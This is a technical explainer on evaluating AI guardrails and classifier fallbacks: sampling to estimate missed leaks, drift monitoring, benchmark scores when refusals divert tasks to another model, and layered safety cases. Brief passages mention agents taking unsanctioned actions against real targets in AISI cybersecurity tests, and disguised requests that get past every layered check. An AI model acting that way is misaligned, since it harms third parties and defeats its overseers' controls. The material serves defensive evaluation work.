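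Some published figures have this problem in a less obvious form. In 2021, Facebook's systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. Facebook (2021) pointed out that this "proactive rate" doesn't measure how much hate speech the company misses. According to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*, internal documents contained an estimate that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of the hate speech on its platform, though Facebook has repeatedly disputed such claims. The two figures are compatible. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and the company removes 400, including 388 that it found itself, its proactive rate is 97% and its recall is 4%.

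Precision is much easier to measure, because the team has a list of everything the guardrail blocked. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it acted on. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the middle of 2026, which means that about one in every 11 or 12 enforcement actions was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both error rates can be true, because the first is a share of enforcement actions and the second is a share of all content.

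### Estimating the misses

To find out what the guardrail misses, staff have to read replies that it allowed. Suppose they read a random 5,000 of the shop's 999,400 unflagged replies and find no leaks. With no leaks in n replies, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n, here 3/5,000 or 0.06%. At that rate, the unflagged replies would contain about 600 leaks. The guardrail caught 200 leaks, so its recall could be anywhere from 25%, which is 200/(200 + 600), to 100%. To show by this method that recall is at least 90%, staff would have to read about 135,000 replies without finding a leak.

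Staff can learn more from reading 5,000 replies if they read a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely than among those that scored near zero. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged replies have fairly high scores and 989,400 have low ones, and staff read 2,500 from each group. They find ten leaks among the high-scoring replies and none among the low-scoring ones. Each leak counts as four because they read one in four of the high-scoring replies, so they estimate 40 misses. The guardrail caught 200 leaks, so its estimated recall is 200/240, or 83%.

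The 95% interval for the 40 misses is roughly 22 to 70, so recall is between 74% and 90% if the low-scoring replies contain no leaks. A plain random sample of 5,000 would have had an 82% chance of including none of the 40 misses.

The estimate of 40 misses depends heavily on the assumption about low-scoring replies. Staff read only one in 396 of them, so one leak among those they read would have raised the estimate to 436 and lowered recall to 31%. Even though they found none, there could still be about 1,190 misses, compared with 600 for the plain random sample, in which staff read more low-scoring replies. Sampling more heavily near the threshold gives a far better estimate of the misses that the detector nearly caught, but less protection against leaks that it doesn't recognise at all, such as phone numbers written out in words.

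The team needs other evidence about low-scoring leaks. It might have 300 real leaks that people found without the detector's help. If those 300 are typical and none of them gets a low score, at most about 1% of all leaks do. That would add about three misses and leave recall between roughly 73% and 90%. The team can also keep sampling. If staff read 2,500 low-scoring replies every month for a year and find no leaks, the upper limit on leaks among such replies falls from 1,190 to about 100 a month.

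Weighting also magnifies reviewers' mistakes. If a model judge wrongly labelled 0.5% of harmless replies as leaks, it would report about 12 false leaks among the 2,500 low-scoring replies. After weighting, these would add nearly 5,000 to the estimated number of missed leaks. A person should therefore confirm every leak that a judge reports.

### How large platforms sample

Large content platforms have used this kind of sampling for years. YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for, explains how YouTube calculates this rate. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube sorts views into four groups by score, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet. It then draws a random sample from each group, and trained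 reviewers decide which sampled videos break the rules. The classifier's scores affect which videos the reviewers watch, but the reviewers alone judge them, so the measurement isn't circular.

Barnett works through an invented day with 4,000 sampled views and a true violation rate of 0.2%. The riskiest group has 1% of views and gets 6.4% of the reviews. The least risky group has 80% of views and gets 52.5% of the reviews, because it contains a fifth of all violating views. With this split, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for plain random sampling. Random sampling would need about 70% more reviews to be as precise. This gain is useful but modest compared with the apparent gain in the shop example, where staff read a much smaller share of the low-scoring replies.

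YouTube recalculates the split every day from the previous 90 days of results. If violations start to appear in videos with low scores, YouTube moves more of the reviews to those videos. It samples hundreds of thousands of views per quarter, and estimated the rate for the first quarter of 2021 at 0.18%, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points.

Meta publishes a similar measure, called prevalence. Two people label some samples, and a third settles any disagreements. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta often finds too few examples to estimate prevalence and reports only an upper limit, as the shop had to do with its 600.

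These rates measure how much prohibited content people still see, not the share of violations the guardrail misses. If a shop's assistant rarely produces prohibited content, its rate will be low even if the guardrail does nothing. To calculate recall, the team also needs the number of violations the guardrail stopped.

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into groups. In the simplest version, an item's weight in the draw is

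number of views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. To calculate the result, Dobi and colleagues divide each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item that was twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. They say that if the risk scores get worse, this mostly widens the margin of error and doesn't bias the estimate. Whenever they change the scoring model, they check this by calculating the estimate with both the old and new scores. As in the shop example, though, if the sample happens to contain no low-scoring violations, the margin calculated from it will still be too narrow.

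Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples. This costs about 95% less per 1,000 labels than human review, which makes daily estimates affordable. On test sets that experts had labelled, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of the human reviewers'. People also check a random part of each day's labels. Dobi and colleagues describe how to correct the estimate for the model's errors using the Rogan–Gladen formula, but in daily use they prefer to leave it uncorrected and track the error rates separately. The uncorrected estimate works for following a trend, but for a violation as rare as the shop's leaks, most of the violations it counts could be labelling mistakes.

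### Auto mode and manual approval in real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of real coding sessions from May and June 2026, nobody assigned the sessions to manual approval or auto mode, which is a different difficulty with live data. Among the flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, where 7 is damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

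The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each mode gets flagged. If the safety systems had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. The ranking would reverse only if auto mode sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't give the flag rates or explain what leads to a flag.

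Some users choose their mode by how risky the work is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions include more work that could damage a live database, and they would show more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe. However, Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions are longer too, each one has more opportunities for harm, which makes auto mode's lower figure stronger evidence of its safety.

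Anthropic also gives no counts. Chance would be unlikely to explain the gap if each mode had 500 flagged sessions, but it could reasonably explain it if each had 100, because the figures would then amount to about six sessions against two.

This comparison is not strong evidence for auto mode by itself, but it agrees with Anthropic's controlled study with paid testers, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic could have made a better live comparison during the release by giving a random half of new accounts auto mode as the default, then measuring serious harm in random samples of all sessions from both halves, including those of users who switched modes. If serious harm occurred in 0.1% of sessions in one half and 0.05% in the other, graders would need about 47,000 sessions from each half to detect the difference reliably.

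### What to watch after release

Most of the numbers on a guardrail's dashboard can move for good reasons or bad ones.

| Measure | A rise can mean | A fall can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, by customer group and product | More violations, or a new product with harmless wording that triggers the detector | Fewer violations, attackers who have found a way round, or a check that has stopped running |
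| Delay for the slowest 5% and 1% of checks | Longer messages, overloaded hardware, or more traffic going to a cascade's second stage | A faster detector, or checks that end early with an error |
| Timeouts | A server problem, or users who send very long messages to avoid the check | A repair, or a longer time limit that makes customers wait |
| Overrides of a block by staff or users | More wrong blocks, or people who approve without reading | Better decisions, or an override that is harder to find |
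| Appeals | More wrong blocks, or a more visible appeal button | Fewer wrong blocks, or customers who have given up |

The breakdown by group matters because totals hide changes in small groups. If 5% of the shop's replies are in Spanish and wrong blocks double the flags on them from 30 to 60 a month, the total rises only from 600 to 630, which could easily be chance. Daily figures vary even more. At an average of 20 flags a day, anything from 12 to 29 is normal, so an alarm set at 25 would go off by chance several times a month. Pinterest's system alerts the person on duty only when the rate changes over a week by more than the smallest change its sample can reliably detect.

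A slow change in a guardrail's results, often called drift, can come from the guardrail, the traffic, the policy or the people who label the samples. Meta and Google have reported examples of all four:

- Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes this to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement.
- Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to events in the world.
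- YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its gambling policy, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Some videos that used to be acceptable now counted as violations.
- In late 2025, the figure for nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta says that this came from better training for the reviewers who label the samples, so users may not have seen any more nudity than before.

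The shop can tell these causes apart with two checks. Every day, it can send the same 200 labelled replies through the live guardrail. If the decisions change, the guardrail has changed, perhaps because a supplier updated the model behind it. Every month, reviewers can relabel 200 replies from an earlier month without seeing the old labels. If the labels change, the reviewers or their instructions have changed. If neither check finds a change and the leak rate still moves by more than chance would explain, the traffic has probably changed.

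### Turning errors into test cases

Every confirmed error on live traffic can become a case for the next evaluation. Two people first agree on what the guardrail should have done. Somebody then replaces the personal data with invented data of the same form and saves everything the guardrail received, including the earlier turns and the account record. The case also needs to record which version of the policy applied, because its label may be wrong under later rules. It is useful to add a similar but harmless case to catch fixes that block too much. For example, if the guardrail missed a leaked phone number that was spelled out in words, the harmless case could be a reply that spells out the customer's own number. A fix that blocks every spelled-out number would then fail the test.

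A set of past misses makes almost any new version look good. Suppose the shop used a model judge that misses 10% of leaks at random. If the team collected 100 of its misses and ran the same judge on them again, it would catch about 90. A team that had just rewritten the judge's instructions would probably credit the rewrite. The team should therefore rerun the old version on the same cases several times and compare its results with the new version's.

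The team also has to hold some errors back from the people who tune the guardrail. It should split the errors by fault, since 60 confirmed errors might come from only 20 faults, and variants of one fault in both halves would make the held-out half too easy. Before work on a fix begins, someone outside the tuning team can toss a coin for each fault to decide which half its errors go into. When Constitutional Classifiers++ compared detectors on recorded attacks, it similarly used only attacks from testers whose attacks had never gone into training.

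Engineers need to see and fix a serious leak at once because customers remain exposed, so it can't be kept in the held-out set. A colleague can write new variants of it for that set without showing them to the engineers. Held-out cases also become less reliable with use, because each time the team picks the version that scores best on them, it tunes the guardrail to them a little. During its red-teaming programme, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions that testers had to get answered, and gave testers the old ones for practice. The shop can similarly move its oldest held-out cases into the tuning set every few months and replace them with recent ones.

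Cases from incidents show whether an old fault has come back, but they overrepresent the faults that people notice. The team should therefore store the randomly sampled replies separately, with their weights, and use only those to estimate how often the guardrail fails.

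## Measuring a model that has guardrails around it

Testing a model behind a guardrail also measures the guardrail, which may block a question the model could have answered or send it to a fallback model that gives a different answer. The score therefore applies to a configuration, made up of the model, the guardrails around it and a rule for counting whatever they block. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, say they tested 105 "serving configurations".

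| Configuration | Question that its score answers |
|---|---|
| The model with its guardrails switched off | What could the model do if the protection failed? |
| The model with its guardrails on, counting refusals as failures | What does the model itself do for users? |
| The whole service, including answers from the fallback model | What do users receive? |

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Its guardrail blocks 20 of the 100, including 18 that the model would have got right, and the fallback model gets 14 of those 20 right. The score is 90% for the model alone, 72% with the guardrail if blocked questions count as wrong, and 86% with the guardrail and the fallback model.

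Independent evaluators had to choose between these scores when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately wide safety margins. Most of them couldn't test the model without its guardrails. According to the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with additional guardrails, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

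### How refusals change a score

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model refused many questions, especially ones related to biology and cybersecurity, so the company had Opus 4.8 answer those instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives Vals AI's scores both with this fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with the fallback, at 93.18%, and 94th without it, at 55.56%.

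If both scores come from the same runs, the gap of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. The refusal rate was therefore at least 37.6%, and at most 44.4% because Fable 5 answered 55.6% of the questions correctly itself. Of the questions it answered, it got at least 89% right (55.56/62.4). The guardrail therefore lowered the score far more than gaps in the model's knowledge of science did.

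Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from about 75.1% to 74.9%, even though the GPQA score fell by 37.6 points. The index is a weighted average, so GPQA can have a weight of at most about 0.6%, which means it is either left out of the index or barely affects it. The index mostly reflects tasks on which the guardrails seldom intervened. It could help a law firm choose a model, but a chemistry department would need the GPQA scores.

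Artificial Analysis published blended scores, in which fallback answers from Opus 4.8 count towards Fable 5's result. It recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, where Fable 5 came first with 64.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, the score was 53% and the fallback rate was 9%.

Fable 5's missing score must be between 44% and 53%, because counting the fallbacks as failures can lower the 53% by at most 9 points. Opus 4.8 came second, more than 7 points behind the blended score, at no more than about 46%. If Opus 4.8 got 45% of the diverted questions right, Fable 5 would have scored 49% under the stricter rule and still come first. But Fable 5's score could also have been as low as 44%, so the blended score doesn't prove that it would have led.

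The 8% is a share of benchmark tasks, many of them science questions, so it is compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions. The refusal rate on one set of questions is a poor guide to the rate on another. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 99.4% (1,115 of 1,122 cases) on RareBench, a diagnosis benchmark.

### Tasks that two models share

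An agent's task can take hundreds of steps, and the guardrail may intervene at any of them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on professional work such as preparing financial models or animating a 3D figure. The evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which switches to Opus 4.8 when the classifiers flag something. The switch appears in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so they had to search the logs for it.

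According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards diverted about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the untouched tasks, the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%, and the composite was 22.0%. These figures don't fit together. With 35% of tasks diverted, the composite should be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%,

and a composite of 22.0% would require a diverted share of only about 15%.

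A diverted share of about a third could explain all the figures in the split. Sun and colleagues used a public set of 152 tasks. If 101 were untouched and Fable 5 passed 23 of them, its pass rate on those tasks would be 22.8%. GPT-5.5's reported 23.8% on untouched tasks would then correspond to 24 passes. The other 51 tasks, 34% of the set, would be the diverted ones, and 9 passes among them would give 17.6%. Fable 5's composite would be 32/152, or 21.1%.

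The paper's results table gives 22.0%, which corresponds to 33.5 passes. Since that isn't a whole number, the figure is probably an average over repeated runs, which the researchers did for some configurations, while the split comes from single runs. If so, the discrepancy amounts to one or two tasks.

The split also can't show how much the fallback lowered Fable 5's score. The difference between 22.8% and 17.6% has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the two groups contain different tasks. GPT-5.5 passed about the same share of the untouched tasks as of the whole set (24.0%), so the diverted tasks were probably not much harder for it. A better comparison would run Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each on the diverted tasks, with Fable 5's guardrails off.

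Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores for several tests both with help from a fallback model and with every assisted task counted as a failure. The fallback model had the largest effect on SRE Bench, where it assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 22.90% with the fallback and 10.69% under the stricter rule.

These percentages correspond to 60 passes and 28 passes. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks that it completed alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 assisted tasks (16%). The 42% may overstate the model's true ability, because the tasks that never set off the guardrail may be easier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, assistance was much rarer (23 of 267 tasks), and the stricter rule lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%.

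Counting every assisted task as a failure also underrates a model that did most of the work. LatchBio found that, on most of its biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 usually began the analysis before the safeguards stopped it. In the median such case, the model had produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. If Opus then finishes the task, the result reflects both models' work. An evaluator can report the share of steps each model handled as well as the share of tasks with any assistance.

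### Finding out which model answered

Anthropic's guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how a developer can tell when a fallback has occurred. Some of the details can easily distort an evaluation.

The API uses a fallback model only if the request enables it. The fallback can't be enabled for a whole account or session, so a benchmark script that enables it for the first request but not for retries will get a mixture of fallback responses and refusals. If an agent delegates work to other agents, each of them needs its own setting, and a refusal moves only the affected agent to the fallback model.

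After one fallback, the system may send later turns in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns contain no switch marker, because no switch happened during them. An evaluator who counts markers will therefore undercount the turns that the fallback model handled. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record instead, which lists every model that handled a turn.

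The biomedical study shows how the settings affect a result. Its pipeline logged 1,945 refused items across all benchmarks, and the API response listed Fable 5 as the responding model for each one. The paper concludes that refusals didn't go to a fallback model, contrary to its reading of Anthropic's documentation. But the guide describes the same behavior for requests that don't turn the fallback on.

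On RareBench, only six of Fable 5's answers could be scored. Its reported score for naming the right diagnosis first was 0.36%, which corresponds to four correct answers in 1,122 cases. Three other models scored 20.9% to 27.7%. Dividing by the six scoreable answers instead would give Fable 5 a score of 67%, which would be just as misleading because only those six cases got past the classifiers. The paper rightly says that the 0.36% figure doesn't measure diagnostic ability.

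Evaluators can only count interventions they can see. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's abandoned plan to limit Fable 5 covertly by changing the prompt or the model's internal activations. Under that plan, an evaluator would have recorded a weak answer and no refusal.

### Scores that go out of date

A developer can change a guardrail without changing the model or its name. When Fable 5 returned in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, the evaluation company Mercor tested it again. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June.

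Nearly all the loss came from the half of the benchmark that involves diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other half, which involves connecting software components, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional-services work, the scores were 43.6% and 43.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

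Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which sends blocked prompts to Opus 4.8. The pattern supports this, since the classifier also flagged more harmless debugging requests. But Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall, so if it did equally well on fault diagnosis and nothing else had changed, about 80% of those tasks would have had to fall back to it to produce the 19-point drop. A count of fallbacks would show whether that happened or whether switching models partway through caused further failures.

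Guardrails can also prevent a test even when they don't block any of its questions. Anthropic retains prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for at least 30 days. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning tests, requires model providers to agree not to retain data from its semi-private tasks, because anyone with a copy could train a model on them. It therefore declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch, but said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions.

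ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified results for a later model, including 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's list of models subject to the 30-day rule included only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some owners of private tests did evaluate Fable 5. It was statistically tied with Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, according to The Decoder. A missing score can therefore result from a disagreement over data, and it isn't evidence of how well the model would have done.

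Artificial Analysis addresses the naming problem by adding "with fallback" to the label of such entries, as in a later ranking that *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes. Benchmarks also change: Snorkel AI lists version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam with 122 tasks, compared with 152 in the June set, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Testing with the classifiers off

The released version of Fable 5 would be a poor choice for testing whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its near-zero score on RareBench came from refusals, so a near-zero score on a test of weapons knowledge could mean either that the model knows nothing useful or that the guardrail works. The difference matters if somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the model, because the guardrail would then be gone but any dangerous knowledge would remain.

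Government institutes and developers test dangerous capabilities with the classifiers off, as AISI did in the cybersecurity runs where agents took unsanctioned actions against real targets. The result is a minimum for what the model can do without that protection, because testers with more time or better tools might get more out of it. Switching off the classifiers also doesn't remove the effect of training the model to refuse. Bricken and colleagues note that the API reports the model's own refusals and the classifiers' blocks with the same stop reason, although a category field can tell them apart. Testers should count the remaining refusals separately, or ask the developer for a version of the model that refuses less.

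A result with the classifiers off doesn't show how often the released product would do the same thing. The released Fable 5 could take far fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5 did in AISI's runs, because it has classifiers and most customers don't ask it to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and says the safeguards on its released models would have added a layer of defence.

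It is reasonable to expect the extra layer of classifiers to help, but a team would have to measure how much. It could run the same scenarios in a simulation with the classifiers on and off. If the agent attacked an unauthorised target in 20 of 100 runs without them and in 3 of 100 with them, the classifiers would have prevented about 85% of the attacks in those scenarios. Testers would still need a separate sample of ordinary work to estimate how often such situations arise.

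### Arguing that a release is safe

Developers can combine these measurements into an argument that a release is safe enough, often called a safety case. Testing the model without guardrails shows how much protection the release needs. Testing the guardrails gives an estimate of how much protection they provide, which developers can check against live data.

The shop can make this argument with numbers. Without a guardrail, its assistant would leak about 240 times a month, counting the 200 leaks the guardrail caught and the estimated 40 it missed. If the managers will accept at most 24 leaks a month, the guardrail needs a recall of at least 90%. In the test before release, it caught 36 of 40 leaks, exactly 90%, so the argument seemed to work. On live traffic, its estimated recall was only 83%, which let through about 40 leaks a month instead of the 24 allowed.

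The team could have noticed the problem before release. Catching 36 of 40 leaks gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 77% to 96%, so the test did not establish a recall of 90%. A careful team would require the lower end of the interval to meet the target. Catching 190 of 200 would be enough, because the interval would then start at about 91%.

Anthropic reasons similarly about Opus 5, though mostly without such numbers. It judged that the model's chemical and biological risk didn't exceed that of Mythos 5, and applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity tests, Opus 5 ranked above Opus 4.8 but below Mythos 5, which it trailed by a particularly wide margin at exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, relaxed only for work on vulnerabilities in source code. The capability tests support this ordering of the models,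 but the safeguards need their own tests to show whether they catch enough misuse at a given level of capability.

The safety case for a service with a fallback model has to cover that model's capabilities and guardrails too. Even if Fable 5's classifiers caught every dangerous request, the user would still get whatever Opus 4.8 provided. The safety case also has to cover customers with special access, such as verified penetration testers, who face fewer blocks than the public.

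The argument is weakest where it multiplies the miss rates of several layers. Suppose the model's own refusals, a live classifier and a later review each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of harmful requests would get past all three. But suppose 5% of harmful requests use a disguise that gets past every layer. Each layer can still miss 10% overall, but at least 5% of harmful requests get through, which is at least 50 times the estimate from multiplying.

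Such overlaps are likely when the layers are related language models, because they may all misclassify the same disguised request as harmless. Testing each layer separately can't reveal this. The team has to send the same attacks, including some by people who know how the layers work, through all the layers and count how many get past every one.

Test results also go out of date when the guardrails change. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber classifier in July and loosened its biology safeguards in August, so results from June describe a system that users no longer have. Mercor's scores show how far one update can move results on harmless work. An update can also change the miss rate, which outsiders are much less likely to notice. A developer should rerun the harmful cases whenever it changes a classifier, a threshold or the policy, and use the new results in the safety case.

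The shop can fill this gap with live data, because it can read enough replies to estimate its leaks. Live data is much less useful for a rare catastrophe. If ten people a year seriously tried to get help with a biological weapon and the safeguards missed 10% of them, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none succeeded that year. A developer with worse safeguards could also go a year without seeing a successful attempt, particularly if success left no obvious trace. For this kind of harm, the safety case depends mainly on the tests before release.

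### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to work out which configuration produced a score and whether it still exists.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The model, any fallback models and the benchmark version | Vals AI used Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5, but both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1 |
| Which guardrails were on, and their version | Mercor's score fell by about 10 points after an update |
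| The dates of the runs | Developers may change a guardrail without publishing a version number |
| The interface and fallback settings | The same flag can cause a refusal through the API and a fallback in Claude Code |
| Numbers of refusals and fallbacks, out of all tasks | Rates on Fable 5 ranged from about 8% to over 99%, depending on the test |
| Scores with fallback answers included and with refusals as failures | On GPQA Diamond, the two scores differed by almost 38 points |
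| How the evaluator counted tasks that switched models partway | Neither model did all the work |

For tests with the classifiers off, the report should also say which other protections remained and how often the model itself refused.

Vals AI's result on SRE Bench comes close to this standard. A complete entry might read: "Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort, API with fallback to Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, guardrails as of 1 September 2026. This configuration passed 60 of 262 tasks (22.90%). A fallback model assisted on 195 tasks. If those 195 are counted as failures, the number of passes is 28 (10.69%)."
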